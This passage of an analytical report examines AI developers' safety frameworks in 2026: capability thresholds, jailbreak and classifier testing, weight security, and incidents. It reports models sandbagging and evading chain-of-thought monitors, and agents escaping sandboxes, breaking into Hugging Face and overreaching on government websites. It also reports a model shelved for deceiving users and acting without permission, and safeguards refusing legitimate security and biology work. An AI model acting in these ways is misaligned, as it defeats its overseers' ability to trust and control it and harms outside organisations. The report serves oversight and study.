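| Speed | Double the rate expected without significant help from AI | Double that rate, and also double the fastest sustained rate seen without such help |
| Outlook | The trend "could lead to even greater acceleration" | The trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration" |

"Sustained" means over at least three generations of models. In an invented example, the fastest sustained progress before AI began to help was 10 points a year on a capability index. This year, progress without AI would have slowed to 6 points, but with AI it reaches 13. The model meets the speed test under the April wording, because 13 is more than twice 6, but not under the July wording, because progress would have to reach 20.

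Anthropic's aim of detecting the start of runaway self-improvement supports the stricter test. The July version is also somewhat easier to check, because past rates are recorded, while the rate of progress without AI can only be guessed. But it gives a later warning. In the example, AI already accounts for more than half of all progress, and the pace could rise abruptly if the cause of the slowdown went away.

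Judging whether any model met the April wording is harder than for CB-2, because it depends on that guess about progress without AI, and two reasonable people could disagree about the guess by a factor of two. Anthropic had faced a similar problem before the rewrite. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two research thresholds at the time, the one for entry-level research work. But it wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It responded by publishing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which the old policy required only if a model crossed the threshold.

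### Why a low score may not mean low ability

A capability test is much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, longer runs or further training might reveal more ability. Developers have sometimes done this work, called elicitation, badly. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

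The same revision of Anthropic's policy removed a safety margin. Under the first version, Anthropic aimed to test models early enough that they would stay below a danger threshold even if their scale increased sixfold. Anthropic found that nobody could predict capabilities well enough to set the size of such a margin, and replaced the figure with a general requirement to make informal forecasts.

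A test also becomes less useful once most models score near the top, because it can't distinguish a model slightly over a threshold from one far beyond it. OpenAI retired two of its cyber tests for this reason before it assessed Astra, and is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge and unpublished-protocol tests in biology. If it drops both, only two of the four tests behind its High rating will remain, and Astra fell short on one of those.

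Some tests turn out to measure the wrong thing. OpenAI retired a biology test in which a model had to pick the one working protein from five candidates. The model wasn't supposed to know that only one worked, but some unfinished versions of Astra inferred this from a setting in the test environment whose name contained "single_true". Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that a research paper Anthropic published in November 2026 lists such shortcuts and contaminated questions among the weaknesses of current safety tests. The paper recommends new and varied test material, which is what OpenAI had built for the V8 flaws.

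A model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. To check whether Astra could deliberately do badly, OpenAI told it to. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A drop of the same size on the tacit-knowledge test would have taken Astra from 90% to about 74%, below the threshold.

OpenAI then looked for signs of sandbagging in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read this reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a set of programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

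This shows an ability that OpenAI had ordered the model to use. When OpenAI only mentioned on the multiple-choice test that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra did not try to hide anything. But in a separate test, where OpenAI told the model to attack a decoy, just knowing about the monitor led Astra to write much less reasoning, and sometimes none. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, and that its scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly. He worries that sandbagging might explain such results, though small declines also happen for ordinary reasons. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) also reported in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

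Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, would most undermine the "not reached" findings in the table of determinations. It wouldn't undermine a positive finding like the one on cyber, because a model can't fake a working attack on a real browser. Precautionary ratings are also fairly reliable, as long as the developer would keep them after a low score.

### What outside testers found

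Outside testers can catch some of these errors, and several examined Astra before its release. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested versions with and without training to refuse dangerous biology requests, and OpenAI turned off its content filters for these tests. Astra got the highest scores SecureBio had seen on two sets of virology questions. On two other tests of biological knowledge, it matched or trailed GPT-5.6 Sol. It did better at longer tasks. The version without refusal training reached 83% of the published performance when asked to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

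SecureBio also tested whether the model could help someone get past screening. The model's average score barely changed, but one response was the first to earn full marks on both criteria. The reviewers doubted that the approach in that response would be efficient and reliable in practice. On the whole, these results fit OpenAI's view that Astra is similar to its predecessor in biology, with the clearest gains on tasks that a model does on its own.

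Britain's AI Security Institute studied whether Astra's written reasoning is a reliable guide to what the model is doing. It found that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a person up to about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also followed instructions about the content of its reasoning in 93% of cases, up from 48%. Both abilities would help a model conceal sandbagging, though Astra's control over its reasoning weakened considerably over longer stretches.

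The institute cautioned that its time was limited, that it couldn't complete its tests of longer tasks, and that contamination might have inflated the maths figure. It did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall.

OpenAI decided Astra's rating, weighing these organisations' results alongside its own. They also depended on OpenAI for access to the model. OpenAI could therefore rate Astra Critical even though Irregular had seen no success against fully hardened targets. A developer could just as easily disregard an outside result to reach a lower rating.

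## How well the described safeguards hold up in tests

Once a developer decides that a model may have reached a danger threshold, it has to keep the dangerous ability away from people who would misuse it. Developers describe several layers of safeguards, each aimed at a different kind of attacker.

### What happens to a dangerous request

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse requests for help with pathogens, so the model may turn down people who ask openly. OpenAI also trained it on attempted jailbreaks, to stop some of the people who disguise their requests.

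If the model starts to answer anyway, programs that detect harmful content, called classifiers, may block the answer. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower model, which identifies the kind of threat an answer poses and blocks high-risk answers. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a classifier that monitors the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. If this classifier detects signs that harmful content is coming, the answer pauses while another check runs.

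Neither layer does much to stop a patient user who splits a project into harmless-looking pieces, so OpenAI also monitors accounts. It worries less about a single bad answer in biology because it expects an attacker would need repeated, tailored help. It can ban a suspicious account or switch it to a setting where the model refuses a wider range of requests. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, but this appears to be optional. Without identifiers, it is much harder to single out one bad user among a business's customers.

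Vaccine researchers and security teams need some of the same help as attackers. Under vetted access, OpenAI checks who they are and relaxes some of the limits, but it still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests. Attackers could exploit this by taking over a trusted account, so OpenAI requires individuals to turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue, its vetted access for cyber defenders.

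Developers also try to fix newly found jailbreaks quickly, and OpenAI has a team on call around the clock. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released a first framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks that get past a model's cyber safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. A shared scale should help developers decide which jailbreaks to fix first.

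The model may also act without permission inside the company. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company tightened the isolation of its test environments and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company encrypts saved copies of the model and monitors everything the model does internally, including its written reasoning.

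### Astra's refusals

OpenAI's headline result is that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gains in biology were much larger:

| Jailbreak prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% (interval 3.6 to 8.1) | 97.3% (95.6 to 98.7) |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% (7.4 to 13.5) | 98.2% (96.8 to 99.5) |
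| Cybersecurity | 59.0% (53.9 to 64.1) | 91.5% (88.4 to 94.4) |

OpenAI tested the models alone, without the classifiers that guard them in normal use. It also told attacker models to write prompts that would break earlier GPT models, so it expected those earlier models to do badly. These figures therefore don't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with nine in ten dangerous biology requests from the public.

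The comparison therefore makes Astra look somewhat better than it is. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise one attacker's style, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. But the prompts were fixed, and a real attacker would adjust to Astra's responses. OpenAI ran a separate test with attackers that adapt over several turns, in which the model fails if even one attempt succeeds. Astra again did better than earlier models.

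SecureBio got a less impressive result from a version of Astra with safeguards. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave substantive answers to the rest, about one in six. SecureBio and OpenAI may differ on which requests a model should refuse, and SecureBio noted in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that the answers that get through vary in risk.

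Four private companies also tried to jailbreak Astra with its safeguards on. They could see which layer had blocked them, which ordinary users can't, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own testers, who also had access to the model's written reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits. OpenAI says it has put mitigations in place. One part of this search used an estimated 200,000 GPU hours. The four companies' failure is good evidence that jailbreaks have become hard to find. But OpenAI thinks any model of this kind probably has some universal jailbreaks, which work across many different forbidden requests without a redesign for each.

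### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published more about how well its classifiers resist human attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to generate many example conversations, and Anthropic trains two classifiers on them. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

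Anthropic invited 405 people to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Nobody got more than six answers with detail similar to the unguarded model's. Sharma and colleagues traced one apparent success to a software error that let a little more text through after the classifier had flagged the response.

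The prototype also refused many harmless requests, which made it impractical. Sharma and colleagues then built a more usable version, which increased the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. But the 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so they don't show that the usable version was equally strong.

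Human attackers later broke classifiers of this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 high-risk attacks in 695,000 queries. An attack counted as high-risk if, on more than five of eight questions, it got at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' effort.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the classifier for requests with one that reads the request and the answer together, and used it alone. Attackers then found 2 high-risk attacks in 226,000 queries, a bit less than half the earlier rate. Luck could explain the difference, since the old rate would produce about 4 attacks in that many queries on average, and 2 or fewer about one time in five. But a two-stage version that uses less compute had almost the same rate in a larger test, with 5 attacks in 569,000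 queries, so the improvement is probably real.

The final version screens all traffic with a check on the model's activations that uses very little compute, and sends only suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. The final version flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, whereas the 2025 system had refused an additional 0.38%.

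Cunningham and colleagues also report a fortyfold reduction in computation relative to their own single-classifier system. That system used about 50% more computation than the previous design, so the reduction from the previous design is closer to 27-fold. This is still a large improvement, and developers now have much less excuse for leaving such classifiers out.

All of these results come from Anthropic's own staff, and the rewards may not have attracted the best attackers. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. Two that Cunningham and colleagues tried on Claude Opus 4 cut its accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. Such a jailbreak would be much less useful to an attacker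 who needs reliable answers and can't tell which ones are wrong.

### Minutes, hours and dollars

Outside tests suggest that good safeguards slow experts down but don't stop them. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers to forbidden requests were about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so the jailbreaks don't seem to have caused the loss of accuracy that Cunningham and colleagues measured.

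An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse on one leading model. On another, released six months later, experts needed more than 7 hours and had to invent a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

Progress was very uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models. Safeguards were usually weaker outside biology, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers make.

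Later tests fit this explanation. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026 by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, compares the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300.

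Weaker safeguards at some developers matter for the stronger developers too, since an attacker can choose which model to use. Alongside the results, FAR.AI published a proposed minimum standard consisting only of defences that at least one developer already runs, so the weaker developers could adopt them without waiting for new research.

### What a second layer adds

Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak prompts. If a classifier behind it missed 5% of these prompts (a hypothetical figure) and the two failed independently, about 0.4% would get past both (0.085 × 0.05). But if every prompt that got past the classifier also got past the model, 5% would get past both, the same share as with the classifier alone.

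| | Failures independent | Same prompts defeat both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance per attempt | 0.4% | 5% |
| Attempts for a better than even chance of success | 163 | 14 |
| Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts | 8% | 64% |
| Chance of at least one success in 200 attempts | 57% | Almost certain |

Even in the good case, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. Account monitoring makes the low success rate per attempt useful by limiting the number of attempts. If the developer bans the account after 20 attempts, the attacker's chance falls to 8%, but making 20 attempts from each of ten accounts brings it back to 57%.

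OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them, so it is clearly aware that both could fail on the same prompt. It doesn't publish how often that happens, and without that figure outsiders can't tell which column of the table is closer to the truth.

The calculation also assumes that each attempt is independent. That assumption fails for a universal jailbreak, which an attacker can reuse until the developer fixes it. The average refusal rate then matters much less than how long a universal jailbreak takes to find and how long it keeps working.

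### Stolen weights

None of these layers protects against someone who steals the model's weights, because the thief runs the model outside the developer's systems and can retrain it to stop refusing.

A December 2026 test gives some idea of what the thief would get. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the British institute switched off the safeguards of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and had them attack a simulated company network that was well defended and had no planted way in. Both models took control of their target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The test doesn't show that the models could break into any well-run company, because the network had no human defenders and a configuration mistake made their starting position easier than the institute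 had intended.

RAND ranks its five security levels for model weights by the attackers they should withstand:

| Level | Should withstand |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

Moving from SL3 to SL4 on RAND's scale of security levels is the hard step for a company, and Anthropic has not promised to take it unilaterally. OpenAI lists access controls, limits on data leaving its networks, monitoring for theft of weights and an insider-threat programme, but does not say which RAND level these measures would meet.

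Much less public evidence exists on how well developers protect model weights than on how well they prevent jailbreaks. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a chatbot, but only an invited tester can lawfully try to steal its weights, and a company has good reason not to publish what that tester finds. Weight theft is also permanent, whereas a developer can fix a jailbreak the day after someone reports it.

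### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so it has no more control over them than a developer whose weights were stolen. UK AISI notes that basic techniques cheaply remove a downloaded model's refusals, that users can turn off any extra classifiers, and that the developer can't patch weaknesses after release. The remaining option is to make sure the model never learns the dangerous knowledge.

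The most promising work removes dangerous material from the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data. The models knew much less about biological threats but were no worse at unrelated tasks. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of text about such threats, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand.

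The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. They were also small by current standards, and a larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. Filtering seems poorly suited to cybersecurity, where the skills needed for attacks are close to those needed for good programming. UK AISI called the evidence for filtering early and thought it unclear how targeted and effective the method can be in practice.

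OpenAI took a different precaution before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Besides filtering some of the training data, it retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. The retrained model fell short of the High threshold, so OpenAI released the original models. This test is sensible because it measures the model that attackers could make. But it gets harder to pass as open models improve, and a developer that fails it has no safeguard to add and can only withhold the model.

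The Future of Life Institute found no published framework from DeepSeek or Z.ai, two other developers of open models. According to AISI, their recent open models are only 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber ability.

UK AISI argues that safeguards on closed models are useful even if open models catch up, because they give defenders time. While only well-guarded models have a dangerous ability, defenders can use it to fix software or prepare for attacks before it becomes cheap and widespread. A few months may be enough to patch a browser, but probably not to build up a country's stock of vaccines.

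### What safeguards cost biologists and security researchers

A low overall rate of wrongful refusals can hide a much higher rate for a small group of users, such as virologists. Anthropic's newest classifiers flag 0.05% of requests. If 1 request in 200 concerned advanced biology, and all the flagged requests came from that group, the classifiers would block one in ten of the biologists' requests. The 1 in 200 is a hypothetical figure, and some of the flagged requests may deserve to be blocked.

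Astra's better protection in biology also led it to refuse more harmless requests. In SecureBio's test, it refused 4.7% of them, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own test, the rate rose less, from 1.1% to 2.2%.

The safeguards hinder security researchers more, because their work looks like an attack. To prove that a flaw is serious, they often write a program that exploits it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorised simulated attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. People without vetted access therefore get very little help with this work, even for entirely defensive purposes.

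OpenAI admits that the safeguards cause more friction than it ultimately wants. It warned before the release that they could slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security. It plans to adjust the safeguards over time and widen vetted access in stages. Individual security researchers can apply by verifying their identity, but the biology programme is for organisations, so independent biologists and students outside a participating institution remain under the standard limits.

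## What developers did when their policies were put to the test

Users bear most of the burden of filters and vetted access. A developer that stops a training run or cancels a release bears much of the burden itself, so these decisions are better evidence of its priorities. OpenAI's decisions are the best documented. Between July and October 2026, it twice halted training of its most capable models, slowed work on GPT-6 Astra while it strengthened the safeguards, and cancelled the release that was to follow. Anthropic had similar incidents but at first saw no need to pause.

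### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, several models whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. They communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and reached the internet. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, that it was running with reduced safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* counts at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks, including this one.

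The Preparedness Framework barely covered this situation. The research model was for internal use only, so the rule on releasing models rated High didn't clearly apply. OpenAI had also not yet rated any model Critical.

Testers have a good reason to lower safeguards, because they can't measure a model's ability to attack if it refuses to try. But OpenAI could have monitored the model without spoiling the test, and it wasn't doing so. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and on models that its staff used for their work, which it considered the riskiest cases. It believes that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the attack, which would mean that its public products were better protected than its internal tests.

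OpenAI stopped several kinds of work and restarted them at different times. The dates come from its own posts and from Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*:

| Work that OpenAI stopped | Stopped | Resumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The service that ran programs during training | 20 July | Some training later, under tighter controls |
| Frontier models in research clusters, if they could run code or use the internet | Immediately after the incident | Limited code execution "fairly quickly", the rest case by case |
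| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After the incident | After two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | By 18 August | 28 August |
| Astra work that fell short of new security rules | From 7 August | As each project met the rules |
| Some smaller experimental runs | By 1 September | Still on hold on 1 September |

If the hold on the largest run began on 20 July, it lasted more than five weeks, longer than the two-week pause reported in the headlines.

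### Why OpenAI paused

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) linked the pause to Astra as well as to the attack. It noted that the Preparedness Framework committed OpenAI to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical threshold. If OpenAI paused for that reason, this would be a clear case of a developer stopping a training run because of a written threshold.

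The dates don't fit well with the idea that OpenAI paused training because of its finding about Astra. A two-week pause that began on 20 July would have ended on 3 August, and OpenAI didn't determine that Astra might be Critical until 7 August. OpenAI hasn't published the exact dates, so the pause may have overlapped with the finding. But on 1 September it wrote that it had paused training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its systems. In another post, OpenAI presents the pause as an example of a broader commitment to slow or stop work on any system it can't safeguard sufficiently.

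OpenAI also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". This is consistent with its other statements, because it had other reasons to want the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the safeguards as part of a broader tightening of standards as models improve.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's managers made a judgement after an accident. The general commitment to slow down includes no threshold or test, so if OpenAI had carried on training, nobody outside the company could have shown that it broke a rule.

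OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the pause caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but OpenAI hasn't put a figure on the cost. The new monitoring continuously requires additional computation equal to about 20% of the computation it covers. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company wouldn't pass the cost of the monitoring directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

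Under the new system, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to stop the activity. An agent could therefore act for about an hour after the system detected the activity. Staff would still have time to interrupt an attack as slow as the one Astra made on a browser in OpenAI's tests, but a faster attack could be over before anyone stopped it.

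Outsiders could check parts of OpenAI's account. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings about the attack. The AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, which probably covered most of the pause. They found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes when they announced their findings.

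The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that, under the terms of this access, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The review covered the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, so it can't show how well the replacement works. It also doesn't confirm that training stopped, and outsiders have no evidence of a pause comparable to the records a company has of an attack on its own systems.

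### Astra's delay

The framework affected Astra more directly. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out the Critical level and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

"Slow" is weaker than the halt the framework prescribes for a Critical model. OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to all work on Astra. Projects that already met the rules continued, but a significant number of others were still waiting as of 18 August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

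OpenAI can defend this as compliance, because it had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical and could end any halt by specifying the standard itself. By the time it confirmed the rating on 1 September, it had restarted its largest training run and was two days from releasing the model. Building the safeguards before the rating is certain makes sense, but it also means that OpenAI never had to halt a model it had already declared Critical, so the strictest promise in its framework remains largely untested.

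OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first warning. The company says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but outsiders don't know the original schedule, so they can't tell how many of those days were due to the delay.

OpenAI used some of the time to check for a repeat of the July attack. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the attack and placed decoy targets nearby, to see whether a model would attack those instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but it was measured in simulations, on a problem that OpenAI had just studied closely. It is weak evidence about unfamiliar situations or other models, both of which soon caused problems.

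### The September escape

In September, an agent in a training run exploited a configuration error, gained limited internet access and used a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). This pause was broader than the July pause of reinforcement learning.

In August, OpenAI described network controls designed so that one compromised program couldn't reach the internet by itself. A month later, one configuration error apparently let an agent do so. As far as anyone has reported, the agent did little with its access, but the incident showed that the summer's fixes had left a gap.

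OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October and said the pause had lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start at 20 September. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI decided to pause hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September. If OpenAI paused all its most capable models only then, the full pause lasted about six days, and the 11 days include an earlier, partial pause.

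That Friday, OpenAI had disclosed a separate set of incidents from the summer, in which its agents did more on US government websites than it had asked them to do. At the Department of Education, they found developer keys and used them to get public data. Agents also took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The commission said they had accessed no non-public information. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an education department site. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this.

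OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. This condition is even less specific than a capability threshold, since it depends on the company's own confidence. In the more concrete work behind the decision, teams of agents tried to break out of OpenAI's research environments. Some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed what the agents found and said that they could not "trivially exploit" any remaining route while hiding from its monitors.

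Outsiders can confirm one of these findings. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and that the Brotli project has since published a record of it and released updated versions. Most of the other repairs were to OpenAI's own systems, so the public has to rely on the company's account of them.

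OpenAI also stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that this policy will remain until safeguards improve enough to justify more access. OpenAI acknowledges that internet access is useful for teaching models to browse, so the restriction will make that harder even after training resumes, and it may be a more important concession than the pause.

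### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive and wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models involved in the September pause.

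No capability threshold barred the release. The decision fits OpenAI's policy, which requires protection against unauthorised actions for a model with Astra's hacking skills. But OpenAI had monitors that could stop such actions, and it might have argued that they were sufficient. Instead, it acted in line with its 1 September statement that monitors can't replace good alignment.

How much credit OpenAI deserves for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra depends on whether the model would have sold. A model that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is a poor product as well as a risky one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on CNBC that the cancellation was part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. By his account, cancelling it served both safety and OpenAI's commercial interest. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose post quotes the Journal's interview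 (thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*), still praised OpenAI for cancelling the release and for being open about it. He also pointed out that GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old.

OpenAI lost less from the cancellation than it would have from losing a whole model, because it hoped to do further reinforcement learning on the same base model and build later versions from it. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers waited at most about two months for a successor.

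### Anthropic's different response

In August Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might warrant a training pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were limiting early access to some models and slowing some releases, but only OpenAI had paused training.

Anthropic's own record made this claim doubtful even then. Anthropic and Meta had each reported models that escaped their test environments, and models from both companies had accessed real organisations' systems during evaluations. Britain's AI Security Institute had also documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports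 that most of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and only two from GPT-5.6 Sol. Without knowing how long the institute tested each model, one can't conclude that Mythos 5 misbehaves more often, but its guardrails clearly didn't prevent all unsanctioned actions.

By late October Anthropic had disclosed that Claude had taken a series of unintended actions against outside organisations, including some US government websites. In response, the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems. Some of the actions may have happened before Anthropic introduced its current guardrails, or in environments without them, in which case its August statement could still be true of its normal products. But OpenAI paused even though it could have made a similar argument about July, when its production safeguards weren't running either.

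Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, according to InfoCom. Its policy didn't require this, since in February it had dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. The two companies took similar steps a few months apart, despite having made quite different written promises.

### Disputes about compliance

Anthropic published a short list of its own failures in an October 2024 review. It admitted that some capability tests had lacked basic techniques and that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had also replaced some placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without revising the policy, although an ambiguous passage may have required a revision. Anthropic said that all the shortfalls posed minimal risk and that the extra three days had allowed its teams to do the late tests better.

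A three-day delay in testing hardly matters, and few companies volunteer that they missed a deadline. In response, Anthropic doubled the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushing them. It also concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. The longer interval may well produce better tests, but it also makes the same delay harder to call a breach, and Anthropic did not need outside approval to make the change.

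On 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to independent evaluators who would work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi), but argued that the agreements fell short of the pledge because OpenAI gives each evaluator only the access its assessment needs.

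OpenAI described the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the claim about the accord is plausible. The access is substantial and can include source code, training data and unfinished models. It is still narrower than an employee's, so his complaint seems correct for now. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and a later phase could honour the pledge in full.

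### Thresholds, incidents and competitors

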